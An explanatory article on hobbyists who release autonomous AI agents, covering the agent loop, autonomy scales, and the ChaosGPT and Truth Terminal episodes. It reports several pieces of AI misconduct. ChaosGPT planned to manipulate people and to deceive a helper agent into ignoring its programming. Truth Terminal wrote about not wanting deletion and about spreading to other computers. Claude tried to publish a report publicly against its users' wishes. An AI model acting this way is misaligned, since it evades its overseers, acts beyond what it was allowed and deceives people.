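# Enthusiasts who release autonomous AI agents into the world

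## What it means to release an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and uses the results to choose the next ones. Companies sell agents that write code, fill in forms and answer customers, usually with a person checking the work. Since 2023, a few private individuals have instead given an agent an open-ended goal, sometimes with money or a social-media account, and left it to act on the internet to see what happens. An early example was ChaosGPT, whose creator instructed it in 2023 to destroy humanity. The Decoder's article *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* called the experiment macabre or entertaining, depending on one's point of view.

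An agent's operator is the person who starts it and gives it its goal, accounts and money. Releasing an agent means letting it act on outside people or systems without approving each action. An enthusiast is an operator who chooses to do this on their own behalf, out of curiosity, for art, for profit or on principle, with no plan to rob anyone. How much harm an enthusiast could do depends a good deal on what they hand over to the agent, and understanding that requires knowing how an agent works.

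### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." To use a tool, the model outputs a request in a fixed format, and ordinary code carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

The stock example in Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)* is a question about the weather in San Francisco. Suppose a woman adds an errand to it and types, "If it's going to rain there on Saturday, email my sister and move the picnic indoors." Her agent program sends the model a text containing general instructions, her contact list, descriptions of a weather lookup tool and an email tool, and her request. The model outputs a request for the weather lookup, with the city and day filled in. The program recognises the format,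 queries a weather service, adds the forecast of heavy rain to the end of the text, and sends the whole text to the model again. This time the model outputs a request for the email tool, with the sister's address and two friendly sentences. The program sends the email, adds a line confirming it, and sends the text to the model a third time. The model then outputs an ordinary sentence for the woman and requests no tool, so the program stops.

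That cycle is the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, where one user request might set off hundreds of tool calls. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) writes: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model). Nobody had programmed the order "check the forecast, then write to the sister". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses this difference to distinguish an agent from a workflow, in which a programmer fixes the steps beforehand and the model only fills them in. Words like "chooses" are shorthand for computation here. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, uses them with the same warning.

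The model in this example retains nothing between passes. Its short-term memory is the growing text, which the program resends in full each time. This gets expensive because providers bill by the token, the word fragment that models read. If every pass adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth prompt is 100,000 tokens long, but the program has by then sent 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about five million. Bolin notes that providers can reuse earlier computation when the start of the text hasn't changed, so the computation grows roughly linearly. The text also has a maximum length, called the context window. When the text in Codex nears that limit, the program replaces the history with a shorter substitute, and anything left out is lost unless the agent saved it elsewhere.

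An agent's memory and character are usually stored in files. An agent with a tool for reading and writing files can keep notes from one week to the next, and its operator can store a character there too. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's account of the agents it runs, describes a personality file named SOUL.md, which holds the agent's values and manner of speaking. The agent reads this file at the start of every session, and some operators also let the agent edit it.

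The loop works the same way whatever the tools do. The program that sent the picnic email would make a bank transfer through the same steps if the woman had connected a tool for it.

### Five things to hand over

An operator who wants an agent to do more than a simple errand can give it, in varying degrees, an open-ended goal, money, public accounts, persistence and the freedom to act without approval.

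| Handed over | A little | A lot |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended goal | One errand with a clear finish | "Earn money", with no point at which the job is done |
| Money | A capped budget for running costs | A balance that the agent alone controls |
| Public accounts | Drafts that the operator posts | An account of its own, free to write to strangers |
| Persistence | Runs on request, then stops | Starts itself day and night for months |
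| Freedom from approval | The operator confirms every action | Nobody confirms anything |

Willison's definition includes a goal so that the loop has a place to stop. An open-ended goal removes that stopping point and leaves the choice of means to the model. Staufer and colleagues give "make money" as an example of a high-level objective that an agent must break into smaller ones. An operator would never have thought of many of those smaller objectives, or wanted them. In 2024, Anthropic advised capping the number of passes and testing agents in closed environments, because errors compound over a long run. An enthusiast who sets an open-ended goal deliberately ignores at least one of these recommendations.

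Every agent costs money to run because somebody pays for the model's output, and an operator can also give it a balance to spend or invest. Operators usually do this with a wallet, which is software that holds the secret keys to a cryptocurrency balance. A bank checks its customers' identities and can freeze their accounts, but a cryptocurrency network checks only that the right key signed the payment, so a program can pay and receive as well as a person can. The operator may keep the key and sign each payment personally, load a small sum into the agent's wallet and accept that it may be lost, or give the agent the only copy of the key.

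A public account lets an agent reach people who never agreed to take part. They may not know they are dealing with an AI. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the products in their index don't disclose this by default to users or third parties. An operator who labels the account as AI has handed less over to the agent than one who lets it pass for a person, even if the agent posts the same things.

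A language model does nothing between requests, so a persistent agent needs something to keep starting it. This is usually a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at intervals so that it acts without anyone prompting it. In OpenClaw, a free agent program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published in November 2025, users set this up by editing a text file. According to OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template*, an empty file means no periodic waking, and a line of text gives the agent something to check repeatedly. The other requirements are also modest. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists a free piece of supporting software, an access key for a model, WhatsApp on a phone, basic comfort with typed commands, and a machine that stays on, which can be an old desktop.

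The access key comes from a model provider, a company that runs a language model and sells access to it. The agent program may run on the operator's own computer, but the model normally runs in the provider's data centre, and the program contacts it on every pass through the loop. The provider can therefore stop the agent by cancelling the key, though perhaps not for long, because many agent programs work with more than one model. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes this about Codex, and *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI among the choices in OpenClaw. OpenClaw can also use a model on the operator's own machine, in which case no provider can cut it off. This requires an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers that make up the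 model) anyone can download and run without the developer's further consent.

Freedom from approval is the best-measured item, and the data come from ordinary programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" and stop reading. The program also has a setting that removes all the prompts. Willison titled a passage on working this way "The joy of YOLO mode" (you only live once) and began it with a warning that agents are inherently dangerous, a combination that captures the enthusiast's attitude fairly well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched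 off.

Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automatic check, the default on most of Anthropic's subscription plans since August, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, so people working on their own projects may well do better. Still, an operator who formally approves every action may be supervising very little, and may lose little supervision by no longer approving any.

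### A scale of autonomy

Engineers graded machines by how much the machines left to people long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. For AI agents, it adopts a newer scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which sorts agents by the role left to the user.

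Feng and colleagues give the user a different role at each of five levels. At level 1 the user is an operator, who does the planning while the agent helps on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any moment. At level 3 the user is a consultant, and the agent leads the work but asks about the user's preferences and expert knowledge. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent turns to only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs approval for something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Their "operator" is the most hands-on user, nearly the opposite of an operator who releases an agent and leaves it unattended.

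The scale adds to the five items a clear distinction between autonomy and ability. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. A very capable agent can ask before every step, and an agent with only a calculator can run unsupervised in the background, so even an inept agent can be at the top of the scale. Other authors define the top differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several such scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but one of those scales reserves "full autonomy" for a system that can do all tasks without oversight, which no agent can. Feng and colleagues' definition seems better for studying enthusiasts, because they rarely have any influence on how good the model is but have complete control over how closely they watch it.

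The scale captures freedom from approval and some of persistence, but it gives a level 5 agent with a calculator the same grade as one with a wallet and 50,000 followers. Feng and colleagues would put that difference under "agency", their word for what an agent's tools allow it to do. The levels also describe how an agent is designed to be used, which may differ from how people use it. An approver who approves everything without checking is an observer in practice. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about income: an agent that can earn money once its user gives a simple approval is about as risky as one that earns money alone.

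They are sceptical of level 5, writing that its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases and that it is easier to justify in closed environments, where mistakes can't reach the outside world. Enthusiasts tend to prefer open environments, because they find agents more fun to watch there.

### Enthusiasts, criminals and laboratories

Criminals can hand over all the same things, so a fraudster's agent may also have accounts, a heartbeat and nobody who checks its messages. But the fraudster uses the agent as a cheap way to get a victim's money, which works only if the victim doesn't understand what is going on. An enthusiast mostly wants the agent to run, and often wants an audience. A rough test is whether the plan would still work if it were fully disclosed. Publishing a romance scam's instructions would end the scam, while publishing ChaosGPT's instructions would bring it more viewers.

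Laboratories also differ from enthusiasts in that they mean to keep the agents they test contained. When one gets out, a barrier has failed or a tool has done something nobody foresaw. Anthropic describes a mild case from its own offices. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, though no one wanted it made public, and an automatic check blocked the attempt. An enthusiast's agent has nothing to escape from, because its operator gave it the public account. This makes the enthusiast's case easier to explain and harder to excuse. It also means that better barriers, which would help a laboratory, won't stop an operator who doesn't want to use them.

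These distinctions are harder to draw once an enthusiast stands to profit. Suppose an agent becomes popular and someone issues a memecoin around it, a cryptocurrency token with no underlying business whose price depends on attention and jokes. If the operator holds some of the tokens, they profit from each burst of attention, and the money comes from whoever buys later. Even if the operator has lied to nobody, they now have a reason to exaggerate how independent the agent is, and to keep it running after it starts to misbehave, because outrage also brings attention. Many agents are semi-autonomous, meaning that the operator still selects, filters or approves some of what they do. That isn't dishonest in itself, but it becomes so when buyers think they are paying for a machine that acts alone and the operator has been choosing its posts, because the plan then depends on hiding the operator's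 role.

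## 2023: Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT

Hobbyists were releasing language-model bots to entertain an audience before they had agents to release. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a video about bots he had released on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Mellor (2022) reported in Fortune that he had trained their model, GPT-4chan, on 134.5 million posts from the board. The model imitated the posts well, including their racism. The bots wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, about half of them within 24 hours, according to Kurenkov (2022) in The Gradient. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) recounts that users eventually worked out they were arguing with bots, and that Kilcher then made some adjustments and sent the bots back in. He called the project a prank and asked his critics for one concrete instance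 of harm. But the documentation he published with the model strongly advised against deploying it in the real world without strict limits. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, disabled access to it, but by then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times.

### What Auto-GPT added to a chatbot

Kilcher's bots could do nothing except post. Ten months later, hobbyists got a program that could also search, take notes and make plans. Toran Bruce Richards, the Edinburgh-based founder of a company that applies video-game techniques to other fields, uploaded Auto-GPT to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 30 March 2023. The date comes from Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*

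An ordinary chatbot of that time answered a message and then waited for the next one. A woman who wanted its help starting a shoe business would ask for a plan, look up some prices herself, paste them in and ask what to do next. With Auto-GPT, she typed in a name for the agent, a description of its role and a list of goals, and the program then wrote the follow-up messages itself, a technique The Decoder calls self-prompting. This was an early and rather clumsy form of the loop that sent the picnic email.

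The model broke the goals into a list of tasks. The program worked on whichever task ranked highest, and each result could add new tasks or change the order. To carry out the tasks, Auto-GPT could search the web and save files. Kahn also describes its use of Pinecone, a database that served as a kind of memory where the model could look up documents and its own earlier output. Auto-GPT could also start helper agents, which were further instances of a language model with their own instructions, and send them questions. The blogger thezvi, in *On AutoGPT*, compared the design to a function that calls itself, because the agent keeps splitting a task until it reaches a piece small enough to do directly. How much Auto-GPT can accomplish therefore depends on how large a piece the model can do reliably and whether it splits the task sensibly.

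By default, the program stopped after every step and waited for its user. According to the project's instructions, *Auto GPT*, typing "y" authorised one action, "y" with a number authorised that many in a row, and "n" ended the program. The user could also type feedback. Adding the word "continuous" to the start-up command let the program run without waiting for approval. The documentation marked this mode with a skull, said that it wasn't recommended, and warned that the AI might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". The warning was clear, but it also showed users looking for excitement which mode to try. The user pressed Ctrl+C to stop the program. AutoGPT, as the project now spells its name, still prints the warning.

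Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, built a similar program at about the same time. He had noticed people treating ChatGPT as a start-up co-founder and wondered whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could run the entire company. A friend who saw the prototype named it BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Nakajima's first version didn't execute its own responses, Kahn notes, though other programmers soon wrote versions that acted on the internet. Nakajima described himself as an investor first and not a software developer, and according to thezvi he had GPT-4 write the code. So building a basic agent already took fairly little skill in the spring of 2023.

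Auto-GPT became the most popular project on GitHub within weeks. Some users posted videos of agents finding sales leads or testing software, and others used it to prepare podcasts. Thezvi wrote that it had accomplished "absolutely nothing", then conceded that a few people found it good for market research. He added that the positive reports mostly described things GPT-4 could do with a bit more prodding. The list of limitations for Richards' project described it as just an experiment that probably wouldn't do well in complex business settings, and included a request for anyone who found otherwise to share the results.

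According to the same list, the program was quite expensive to run and users should set a spending limit. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and the first head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Kahn that accidental bills from OpenAI were the most immediate risk. He also said it was easy to imagine such agents becoming difficult to control.

### The ChaosGPT run

On 5 April 2023, six days after Richards uploaded his program, an anonymous user posted a video of a modified Auto-GPT under the title "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, records the title and date. The video lasts almost 24 minutes. Near the beginning, the screen shows that continuous mode is on and then displays Auto-GPT's warning, but the operator continues.

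The operator filled in the same form that the woman with the shoe business would have used, and entered "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" as the role. Inquirer's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To "Destroy Humanity"* (2023) lists the AI's five goals with their explanations: to wipe out humanity, rule the world, spread chaos, manipulate people into obedience and live forever. The explanations are cartoonish. According to the third, the AI finds pleasure in chaos "for its own amusement or experimentation".

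Once the operator confirmed the goals, the model first produced a plan to find the most destructive weapons available, so that it could work out how to use them. The program ran a Google search. The model picked out a Soviet nuclear bomb, tested in 1961, from a news article, and the program recorded the finding. The model then proposed tweeting about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons.

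The agent then started a helper to do more research. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* reports that the helper replied it was focused only on peace. The main agent produced a plan to deceive the helper and instructed it to ignore its programming. When that also failed, the main agent went back to searching Google on its own.

That left Twitter, where the model could try to influence people. According to its reasoning, which Auto-GPT displayed at every step, it needed power before it could have such a weapon, and it could get power by manipulating people. The Decoder noticed that it proposed to do this legally. One of the account's first tweets invited readers to imagine it with the bomb. Another called humans among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence and said the account was committed to eliminating them.

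When Vice reported on the run on 7 April, the account had two tweets and 19 followers. The tweet about eliminating humanity got over 400 likes within a week, according to Know Your Meme. By then the account had started trying to recruit internet personalities to its cause, and the video had passed 100,000 views. Press coverage presumably attracted more of this audience than the agent's attempts at persuasion did.

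### Which model it ran on

Reports differ on which model the operator used. The Decoder names GPT-3.5, which is older and weaker than GPT-4, and says the operator reached it through OpenAI's official interface for programmers. Outlook Business' *After ChatGPT, What Is ChaosGPT, The AI Threatening To Destroy Humanity?* describes Auto-GPT as an application based on GPT-4, and wrongly attributes it to OpenAI. IFLScience quotes the Auto-GPT project's description of its program as "driven by GPT-4". Those two reports are evidence of which model Richards built Auto-GPT for, but they don't establish which one this operator used. Many people ran the program on GPT-3.5 because they had no access to GPT-4.

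Some evidence points to GPT-4 instead. Auto-GPT had a special option for using GPT-3.5 alone, which suggests that the standard set-up used GPT-4 for at least part of the work. In *ChaosGPT*, a discussion thread on OpenAI's community forum, one contributor said that the agent used mostly GPT-4, and another mentioned helpers running on GPT-3.5. Neither gave a source. The helper almost certainly ran on GPT-3.5, as Vice also reported. GPT-3.5 is also slightly more likely for the main agent, because The Decoder is the only outlet here that names a model for this run. OpenAI could have cut off the agent's access to either model.

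### Why it achieved nothing

ChaosGPT's plan went from naming a weapon to posting a tweet, with no step that would have brought anybody closer to owning the weapon. Auto-GPT did have the model criticise its own output, but the same model produced both the output and the criticism, and a confident paragraph about domination could pass for progress.

Mistakes also add up over long chains of steps. An agent that gets nine steps out of ten right and can't repair its mistakes will complete a twenty-step chain about 12% of the time (0.9^20), and taking over the world would presumably require more steps than that. Auto-GPT's users ran into this problem in practice. Thezvi lists their usual complaints that the program got distracted, left work half-finished, or went round in circles until somebody noticed.

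Limited memory made matters worse, because an agent can repeat a search once the first one has dropped out of its context window. It is unclear how much ChaosGPT retained. The Decoder says it could save and read files, while a contributor to the forum thread believed that its memory was stored entirely in its helpers and was lost when the laptop was off. In the published run, ChaosGPT saved only notes on its Google results.

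Most of the agent's tools, which let it search, tweet, save files and talk to helpers, were poorly suited to the purpose. But it could also execute code, and a capable attacker can do a great deal with that. The same contributor wasn't frightened, arguing that most critical systems have passwords and that the agent had no advantage over an ordinary hacker in getting past them. He thought it was closer to a troll bot. His argument seems right for 2023, but models have improved enormously since then, and the argument stops working as they get better at hacking.

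Thezvi had a deeper version of this disagreement with the writer Sarah Constantin. She argued that a dangerous agent would need a model of cause and effect and a goal that stays the same as its picture of the world changes, and that the AI of the time was nowhere near having either. Thezvi agreed that Auto-GPT lacked the second and called this perhaps a fatal weakness, but he expected people across the internet to fix it over years of tinkering by building better software around the model. If Constantin was right, ChaosGPT failed because of something missing from language models altogether, whereas Thezvi's view implies that it was built too early.

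None of these limits came from the operator's restraint. The operator chose about the worst goal possible, switched off the approval step after displaying the warning, and connected the agent to a public account. Two of the five things an operator can hand over, the goal and the freedom from approval, were therefore already at their maximum. Money does not appear in any account of the run, although an add-on for a bitcoin wallet existed. The operator may have left it out as a precaution or may never have considered it.

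The helper refused because OpenAI had trained its models to turn down such requests. That training didn't stop the main agent from producing the villain's plans, probably because the operator had assigned it the role of a villain, while the helper received the request without that context. A safeguard that depends on the wording of the role description does little to stop the operator, who writes that description.

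People who are sure that a machine will fail have no reason to hold back. Nothing worked in this run, so the run doesn't show whether the operator would have pressed Ctrl+C if something had started to.

### A joke or a proof

Vice found the episode funny. Someone had posted the video on the Discord server (a chat forum) for Auto-GPT users with the words "This is not funny", and the Vice article quoted the remark and disagreed with it. Others on the server were horrified, though the community was not usually solemn. One user said that people there streamed their experiments around the clock and that the most common trial task was "make paperclips", a reference to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI with exactly that goal uses up the Earth's resources and humanity with them. ChaosGPT's operator had asked directly for humanity's destruction.

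Contributors to the forum thread on OpenAI's site were split in the same way. Several thought ChaosGPT was obviously a joke and compared it to a cartoon villain who keeps explaining his plans. One pointed out that it posted its secret reasoning in public. Another wanted it shut down immediately, arguing that even the slightest chance of success was an unacceptable risk. This person wrote that ChaosGPT had changed their mind about the proposed six-month pause in AI development, which they hadn't previously supported.

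There are strong reasons to think that ChaosGPT, at least, was a joke. The run hurt nobody, its operator did not hide its purpose, and someone who sincerely wanted to kill everyone would be unlikely to start by making a YouTube channel. Inquirer adds that the program had no motives of its own and was only following its user's commands.

That last point is meant to reassure, but thezvi drew the opposite conclusion. People had long asked why an AI would want to destroy humanity, and he thought ChaosGPT was at least part of the answer: "humans are going to tell it to do that". However stupid an instruction seems, he wrote, it is one of the first things that someone will try. ChaosGPT appeared six days after Auto-GPT, which is good support for his claim.

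These two readings conflict less than they appear to. The first is about one operator's intentions and one agent's abilities, and the second is about what somebody will do once enough people have the software. Even a joke can be evidence for the second, because an agent loop runs the same way whether or not the person who typed the goal was serious. But ChaosGPT doesn't prove that anyone would give the goal "destroy humanity" to an agent they believed could achieve it. Typing those words into a program that struggles to finish a market report takes almost no effort and very little commitment.

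Thezvi was alarmed, but he was glad that people were doing this in 2023. He argues that people are certain to turn language models into agents eventually, and that it's better to start with weak models, when problems are small and there is time to correct mistakes. If people wait until the models are very capable, the first agents will be very capable too, and nobody will have had any practice with them. He calls this an agent overhang. The argument is reasonable, but it only works if somebody acts on the early problems. The forum contributor who came to support a pause responded in that way, while most of the audience was just entertained.

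The extent of the agent's autonomy is hard to establish. The operator never came forward, so the press had little evidence beyond the operator's own video and Twitter account. The video is decent evidence that somebody configured Auto-GPT in this way and that it produced roughly these steps. There is much less evidence that the agent wrote the tweets of the following days. When someone on Twitter mentioned a rival "CounterChaosGPT", the account urged them to keep it running and ended with a hashtag for immortality. A person could have typed that reply as easily as a program. One contributor to the forum thread asked who could say that ChaosGPT was running at all. Another mentioned that Twitter had banned the account.

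## 2024: Truth Terminal and the first agent to attract a fortune

Truth Terminal was the next agent to become famous after ChaosGPT, whose operator never came forward. Andy Ayrey, a researcher and artist from New Zealand, released Truth Terminal on X (formerly Twitter) in mid-2024 and talked about it at length. By early 2025 its cryptocurrency wallet was worth tens of millions of dollars on paper. Ayrey and a crowd of speculators were mostly responsible for that fortune, though the model contributed by writing jokes. Many people nevertheless believed that a machine had set out to get rich and succeeded.

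### Two chatbots and a joke religion

In early 2024 Ayrey spent his evenings talking to Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's newest model. According to Blake Dodge's 2025 profile of him in the technology magazine Pirate Wires, he gently steered the model towards subjects like consciousness and disappearing into the void, where it had few rules to follow. The replies got steadily weirder. To get his evenings back, he set up two copies of Claude to talk to each other endlessly. He gave one instructions full of ideas about self-awareness and told the other to imitate a computer, which stopped it from behaving like a helpful assistant. Ayrey published the roughly 9,000 resulting conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms.

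Ayrey estimated that about a third of the conversations drifted into Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one of them, the two copies wrote the "Goatse Gospels", a mock scripture about an obscene photograph that early internet pranksters tricked people into opening. He thought the joke was likely to spread, and he was interested that two machines had come up with it.

He then tried to make a copy of himself that could keep Claude company. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Agnew identifies the underlying model as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Ayrey fine-tuned it on perhaps 500 megabytes of text, adjusting the finished model's parameters until its output resembled that text. According to Pirate Wires, a mistake in his code gave far too much weight to the things he had said that made Claude refuse. The copy therefore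 learned mainly from his provocations, and it wrote like the forum troll he had been as a teenager.

Truth Terminal's preoccupations came from its training text, partly by accident. Nobody ever typed in a goal for it, whereas ChaosGPT's operator had typed one in. Because Llama is open-weight, no model provider could end the project by cancelling an API key, although ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000* reports that the bot's most frequent conversation partner was still Claude.

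When Ayrey first switched the model on, it wrote that it didn't want him to delete it, and it wrote about getting onto other computers. All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, which retells a TechCrunch article, says he recognised this as the kind of thing AI safety researchers warn about. He also found it funny, in a "weird brain tickly kind of way", and put the bot on X as a playful experiment. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) dates the first posts to June, while Pirate Wires says July.

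### The grant

On 8 July 2024 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted "Free the Truth Terminal" in response to Ayrey's complaint that the bot was still a prisoner on X. In the public negotiation that followed, the account asked for money for a new processor, "AI tunings" and "financial security", and Andreessen offered $50,000 in bitcoin. The account said it was willing to make money, but only in a way "aligned with my core goals", which were fart jokes, poetry and thinking about "the goatse singularity". Andreessen called the terms acceptable, according to IBTimes' *Permissionless Funding* (2024).

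Andreessen then asked where to send the money. According to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, the bot made up a bitcoin address, and anything sent there would have been lost for good. Ayrey created a working wallet and corrected the post, and Andreessen paid on 9 July. Only MDZ, an Argentine news site, reports this part of the story. It's plausible, since language models often invent such strings, and it suggests that the agent needed a person's help to receive its first income.

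MDZ adds that the first expense was $1,000, paid to Ayrey for access to an image generator. According to Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in bitcoin*, the bot also wanted a yacht, and when Ayrey explained that $50,000 wouldn't buy one, it kept asking whether any cost less.

### The coin

The day after the grant, Walker (2024), in *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*, already named a goatse memecoin in the headline as one of the things the money was for. Someone else created the coin three months later.

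In October 2024 the account posted about a "new species of goatse" called Goatseus Maximus and promised to keep writing about it until it existed. On 10 October an anonymous user of Pump.fun, a website where anybody can create a token in minutes, made one with that name and the abbreviation GOAT. The creator sent some of the tokens to Truth Terminal's wallet. According to Index.vn, another user then encouraged the bot to discuss the coin, and it began posting about GOAT as the price rose.

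Protos reports that all GOAT tokens together were worth over $150 million by the following Monday and $225 million by Tuesday. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, gave a figure of $300 million on 22 October. The total passed $1 billion in November and peaked at $1.3 billion, according to Pirate Wires.

Truth Terminal supplied the name and publicity for the GOAT coin, but Ayrey said that neither he nor the agent had created it, according to Protos. Even Andreessen's own firm credits an anonymous developer, although it also says that the grant "sparked Truth Terminal's ambition to launch its own token". Protos describes as fake news the viral story that Andreessen had funded an AI that then launched a coin.

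Seeing how well this worked, scammers and fans made thousands of coins in the bot's honour and sent it some of each, hoping it would mention them. One of these, Fartcoin, reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. The bot's wallet held more than $500,000 a week after the endorsement, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, and Index.vn puts it at $40 million about six months after Andreessen's grant. The Daily Dot, which was sceptical of the whole story, agreed in October that the wallet was real but pointed out that the money had come from memecoin traders' donations. Within weeks, developers were launching their own agents with tokens already attached.

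### How attention became money

A new memecoin costs almost nothing to make or give away. Suppose someone creates a billion tokens that trade at a thousandth of a cent each, and sends one percent of them, worth $100, to a famous bot. The network's records are public, so traders can see the gift and may conclude that the bot now has a stake in the coin. If the bot then posts about the coin, some of its followers buy, the price rises, and news of the rise attracts more buyers. At 30 cents a token, the gift is worth $3 million. The creator, who kept far more than one percent, can sell to later buyers.

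A bot can do this without financial skill if it has an audience and a habit of repeating what people say to it. Truth Terminal had both, and its jokes also gave traders something to buy.

But someone holding $3 million in such a token doesn't have $3 million to spend. The total value in the headlines, called market capitalisation, is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. A few small purchases set that price, but the calculation applies it to hundreds of millions of tokens that haven't changed hands.

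Many memecoins trade against a pool that holds some of the token and some ordinary money. In the usual design, a formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If the pool for this imaginary coin holds 10 million tokens and $3 million, the price is 30 cents. If the bot sells its 10 million tokens, the pool then holds 20 million tokens and $1.5 million. The bot receives the other $1.5 million, half of what its tokens were worth at the original price, and the price falls to 7.5 cents. A holder who instead sold 40 million tokens into the original pool, nominally worth $12 million, would get only $2.4 million, and the price would fall by 96%.

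That calculation leaves out fees, new buyers and panic. Traders watched Truth Terminal's wallet, and they had bought GOAT because the bot seemed to believe in it. If the bot had started selling, many of them would probably have rushed to sell first. An owner can still turn some of a wallet like this into real money by selling slowly while people are enthusiastic, and Dodge was "pretty sure" that Ayrey had become a millionaire. But only Andreessen's bitcoin, which trades in an enormous market, was worth roughly its quoted value.

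### Whose posts were they?

After the grant, Ayrey said that the bot's "tweets are its own", but that he filtered them before posting "to check for isms and infohazards", meaning things like racism and information that does harm by spreading. In October, according to Protos, he acknowledged that the bot was semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion. MDZ, however, says that Ayrey built a connection through which the bot read and posted on its own. Ayrey's own statements, which describe human review, are better evidence.

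Ayrey's interview with Agnew shows that he did more than block bad posts. "I select branches on this," he said, describing how he picked out the salient parts and worked towards novelty. A language model can continue the same text in many ways, so an operator can ask for several continuations, keep the one he likes and repeat the process from there. If he chooses among five continuations at each of ten points, there are nearly ten million possible texts, and the public sees the one he picks. The posts are the model's own in the sense that it wrote every word, but choosing among continuations can still influence a text a great deal, and Ayrey had also written much of what the model learned from. It isn't clear how many of the posts he produced in this way.

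Strangers also had some influence over the account. It once posted about a token because somebody had threatened to put the AI in a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced its contact with the cryptocurrency crowd. A hacker also got into Ayrey's own accounts and, apparently without needing the model, used its audience to promote coins that then collapsed. By Ayrey's account, the hacker gambled the money away in online casinos.

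Truth Terminal is almost the reverse of ChaosGPT on the five things an operator can hand over. Its goal was open-ended, since making fart jokes and spreading a religion have no end point. It had its own public account, openly identified as an AI's, with 63,400 followers by October 2024 and about 250,000 the next year. It persisted for months, but with a person tending it. It had a fortune in its name, but nobody has shown that it had exclusive control over any of it, because Ayrey set up the wallet and, as Protos points out, could change the bot's code or shut it down whenever he liked. It also had little freedom from approval, with Ayrey somewhere between a collaborator and an approver on the scale from Feng and colleagues.

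Truth Terminal got a billion-dollar coin even though its editor made it less independent than ChaosGPT, which ran without approval and had hardly any followers at first. The editor had good taste in jokes and probably helped by discarding the dull ones. An agent's effect on the world can therefore be a poor guide to its independence, and closer supervision may even increase that effect if the supervisor wants the agent to succeed.

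### Persuasion and Ayrey's aims

Ayrey preferred to say that the model had influenced him. In a post of 21 October 2024, which IQ.wiki reproduces, he described how a "misaligned language model persuades human" to give it an X account and build tools for it. (A misaligned model is one that doesn't behave as people want.) He told Agnew that the model's humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf, and that its first messages about deletion had disturbed him so much that he lost sleep.

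This is partly a performance. The model was imitating Ayrey and he was choosing its best lines, so part of what charmed him came from himself. He told Agnew that such models are "really good simulations of people" and that users don't realise they are talking to a kind of mirror. Text about escape would also be expected from a model trained on conversations about machine consciousness, and no report of the case describes Truth Terminal copying itself to another computer. Still, Ayrey gave it the account, the wallet and the tools, which suggests that an agent that asks for more freedom in an entertaining way may get it even from someone who understands how such models work.

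His stated serious purpose is AI safety. Future models will be trained on today's internet text, so he wants to fill the internet with stories in which people and AIs treat each other well. His laboratory, Upward Spiral, works on training models to absorb such values. He argues that a large and varied population of friendly AIs would be safer than a few models owned by big companies, because no single bad actor could do much damage. Best of AI's *The promise and warning of Truth Terminal* (2024), another summary of TechCrunch's reporting, reports that he also warns about the dangers of decentralised AI.

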